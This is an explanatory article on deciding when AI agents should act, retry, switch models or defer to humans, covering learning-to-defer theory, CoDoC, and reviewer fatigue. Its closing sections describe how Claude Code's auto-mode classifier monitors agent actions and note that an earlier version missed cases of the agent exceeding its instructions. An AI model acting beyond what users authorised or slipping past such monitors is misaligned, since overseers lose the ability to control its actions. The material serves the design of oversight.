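Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without a critic before deploying it. When they did this with Qwen on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so they predicted that the critic would help. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

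The formula adds little to the pilot. With the unrounded failure rate, it gives 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, the same 4.7-point gain that the pilot found. An operator could compare the two success rates without calculating r and d. But knowing r and d helps explain a bad result and gives a rough idea of what would happen if the tasks became easier.

A 50-task pilot is also imprecise. At a success rate of 10.7%, it produces about five successes per round, which is very few for estimating how often the critic turns a success into a failure. The 2.8-point gain is uncertain too, because it was the best of four versions and the study could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more.

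### Interrupting a run and handing it over

An interrupted agent has to recover by itself, while a deferred case goes to someone else. The formula still works for deferral, but r then depends on how often the recipient succeeds where the agent would have failed, and d depends on how often the recipient fails where the agent would have succeeded.

Suppose 20 of 100 runs would fail, and a predictor flags 16 of those 20 along with 16 of the 80 that would succeed. The table compares two responses to these 32 flagged runs.

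| Response | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the agent, which rescues 20% of flagged failures and spoils 35% of flagged successes | 3.2 | 5.6 | −2.4 |
| Hand over to a person who is right 90% of the time | 14.4 | 1.6 | +12.8 |

The predictor is identical in both rows, but the handover requires 32 reviews.

Handovers have also worked better than interruptions on ALFWorld, though with different models. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) cites ReDAct, in which a small model passes a decision to a larger one when its uncertainty is above a threshold. The small model did as well as the larger model alone by passing on about 15% of its decisions.

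### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

The right response also depends on why the agent would fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three reasons coding agents fail to fix reported software issues.

| Cause | What it means | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Hard issue | Most models fail on it | Stopping, or asking a person |
| Weak model | This model fails on many issues | Switching to a stronger model |
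| Bad run | The same model solves the issue on other attempts | Retrying |

As in the studies described earlier, failure predictors mostly detected which issues were hard. Shi and Assunção also tested whether the predictors detected anything else, using 3,492 runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 500 issues. Once they accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's general ability, reading the agent's work improved the prediction by an amount statistically equivalent to zero.

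A predictor that only identifies hard issues is nearly useless for deciding when to retry. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy issues, solving 90% of them, and 50 hard ones, solving 10%. A predictor that flags every hard issue catches 45 of the 50 failures. But if the system restarts all 50 flagged runs from scratch, it discards 5 successes and can expect 5 new ones, so it gains nothing. A retry would usually fix the 5 failures on easy issues, but the predictor missed those. If the system instead passes the flagged issues to a programmer who can solve 60% of them, it gets 30 solutions instead of 5.

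Retrying could still be worthwhile if a predictor could recognise bad runs. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and the issue's difficulty accounted for 53%. But Shi and Assunção cite a published system that gained only 0.2 points by restarting runs when its predictor raised an alarm.

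Switching models is often less useful than it looks. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the issues, and 86.8% were solved by at least one model. This doesn't show that choosing a model for each issue would gain 10 points, because chance alone can produce such a gap. Suppose model A solves any issue with probability 0.7 and model B, independently, with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds on 88% of issues, even though A is always the better choice. Running A twice would do better still, at 91%.

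Shi and Assunção found that the observed 10-point gap was no larger than chance would produce among models with the same relative strengths on every issue. A router they trained to pick a model based on the text of each new issue gained 0.4 points (confidence interval −1.8 to 2.9). Sending every failed issue to one fixed second model gained 6.9 points, but this assumes that the system could recognise every failure. And 45% of all failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved, so switching between them could not have helped.

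### Comparing the agent with the recipient

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every deferral, which is reasonable if the recipient is equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the resulting problem learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. It should normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide. Similarly, if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

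Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, to make the fewest errors, a system should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on the case at hand. They also allow for a cost of asking the expert. Let p and C again be the agent's chance of being right and the cost of an error, h the recipient's chance on the same case, and k the cost of the recipient's time and the delay. In place of Chow's fixed cost, deferring now costs (1 − h)C + k on average, so the agent should act when

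p > h − k/C.

The table applies this to two refund requests, with C = 20 and k = 1.

| Case | Agent's chance, p | Reviewer's chance, h | Act if p is above | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable receipt | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 | Act |
| Disputed claim | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | Defer |

The agent is much less sure about the receipt, but the reviewer can hardly read it either, so a review would not be worthwhile. Asking the customer for a better photograph might be better than either deciding alone or deferring to the reviewer. The agent is probably right about the disputed claim, but the reviewer is reliable enough to be worth consulting.

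To use this rule, an engineer needs to estimate h as well as p, which requires a record of the recipient's decisions on cases with known outcomes. A second formula fitted to that record can predict when the recipient will be right. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the model and the deferral rule together, so that a model of limited ability can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. A company that rents its agent's model and can't retrain it can't use this method.

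### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images that works even when the diagnostic model can't be retrained. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, with missed diseases and false alarms weighted as the clinic chooses. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better.

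Since diseases are rare, there may be few sick patients at any one score. The dataset used to fit CoDoC for British breast screening had 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. This smoothing mattered most at a US hospital with much less data.

In British screening, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women, and the cases it deferred went through this usual process. CoDoC would have reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, while detecting the same share of cancers.

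CoDoC did not help everywhere. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested it with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. All five were more accurate than the radiologists, but deferring some cases to the radiologists still reduced false alarms for three of them. For the two best systems, the researchers used the test answers to find the best possible deferral rule based on the confidence score, and it gave almost no improvement. An operator can run the same check before building a deferral system. If even a rule fitted to the test answers doesn't help, a better-fitted rule using the same score won't either.

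These results come from past records, in what Google DeepMind (2023) called "hypothetical medical settings". The clinicians had read ordinary batches of images and may perform differently on a batch of only the cases that a machine found difficult. Dvijotham and colleagues say clinics still need to test the system on new patients. Other researchers have since adopted the approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that chooses between a model and a radiologist. The system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

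### Deferring to a weaker recipient

Bailo's experiments with the video game Doom show when a weaker recipient can and can't help. A fast model chose commands such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and passed the choices it was least confident about to a slower model that reasons before answering. Bailo counted a choice as correct if it matched a rule-based program's verdict.

The strongest fast model was right 86% of the time and the reasoning model 69%. Deferring to the reasoning model never raised accuracy above 86%, and deferring the 30% of choices where the fast model's confidence was lowest reduced it to 84%. The reasoning model was evidently no better than the fast model even on those choices.

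But another fast model, which was right 56% of the time, improved to 67% by deferring 30% of its choices to a reasoning model that was right only 50% of the time overall. To produce that 11-point gain, the reasoning model must have been almost 40 points more accurate than the fast model on the deferred choices. The fast model was confident in fights and at doors, which it handled well, and unsure about exits and items, which it handled badly. An operator should therefore compare the accuracy of the agent and the recipient on the cases the agent would defer, rather than overall.

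A slow recipient may also answer too late. In live play, the game continued while the reasoning model produced a plan. In the versions where the model was given some basic advice about Doom and its plans stayed in effect, the typical plan was based on an image that was 9 to 29 seconds old.

### When reviewers are short of time

If more cases are worth deferring than reviewers can handle, the operator should defer those with the highest h − p, the number of errors prevented per review. The table shows a hypothetical day's work for an agent whose reviewers have time for 60 cases.

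| Type of case | Cases | Agent right | Reviewer right | Errors prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear policy | 40 | 55% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Disputed claim | 60 | 70% | 95% | 0.25 |
| Unusual payment | 100 | 85% | 97% | 0.12 |
| Routine | 800 | 98% | 99% | 0.01 |

If the agent defers its least certain cases first, the reviewers receive all 40 unclear policies and 20 disputed claims, and prevent 1.2 + 5 = 6.2 errors. If it defers the 60 disputed claims instead, they prevent 15.

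The table also shows what more reviewing time would be worth. The next review would go to an unusual payment and prevent 0.12 errors. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, this review would save 2.4 in error costs, so the company should pay for another 100 reviews a day. The unclear policies and routine cases aren't worth reviewing even if reviewers have time to spare. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for choosing between several experts and for controlling how much work each one gets.

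This calculation treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy can fall as the number of reviews grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, sending fewer requests alone would probably not make such reviewers reliable, since most of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

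### A product in which the agent doesn't decide alone

Anthropic ran this experiment to support a change to its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask users before running most commands, and they approved 97% of these requests. Since August 2026, the default on several plans has been "auto mode", in which a separate classifier decides which of the agent's actions to block. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large.

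Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions, except low-risk ones such as reading files. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A quick first pass blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks the blocked actions. In tests on Anthropic's internal traffic, the second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

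When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and then either looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. A false alarm therefore usually means one extra attempt, which causes little disruption and takes none of the user's time.

In auto mode, a separate classifier can stop the agent's actions. It applies written rules about danger and about what the user has authorised, rather than statistically predicting success, so it will allow a harmless edit that is almost certain to fail. An earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
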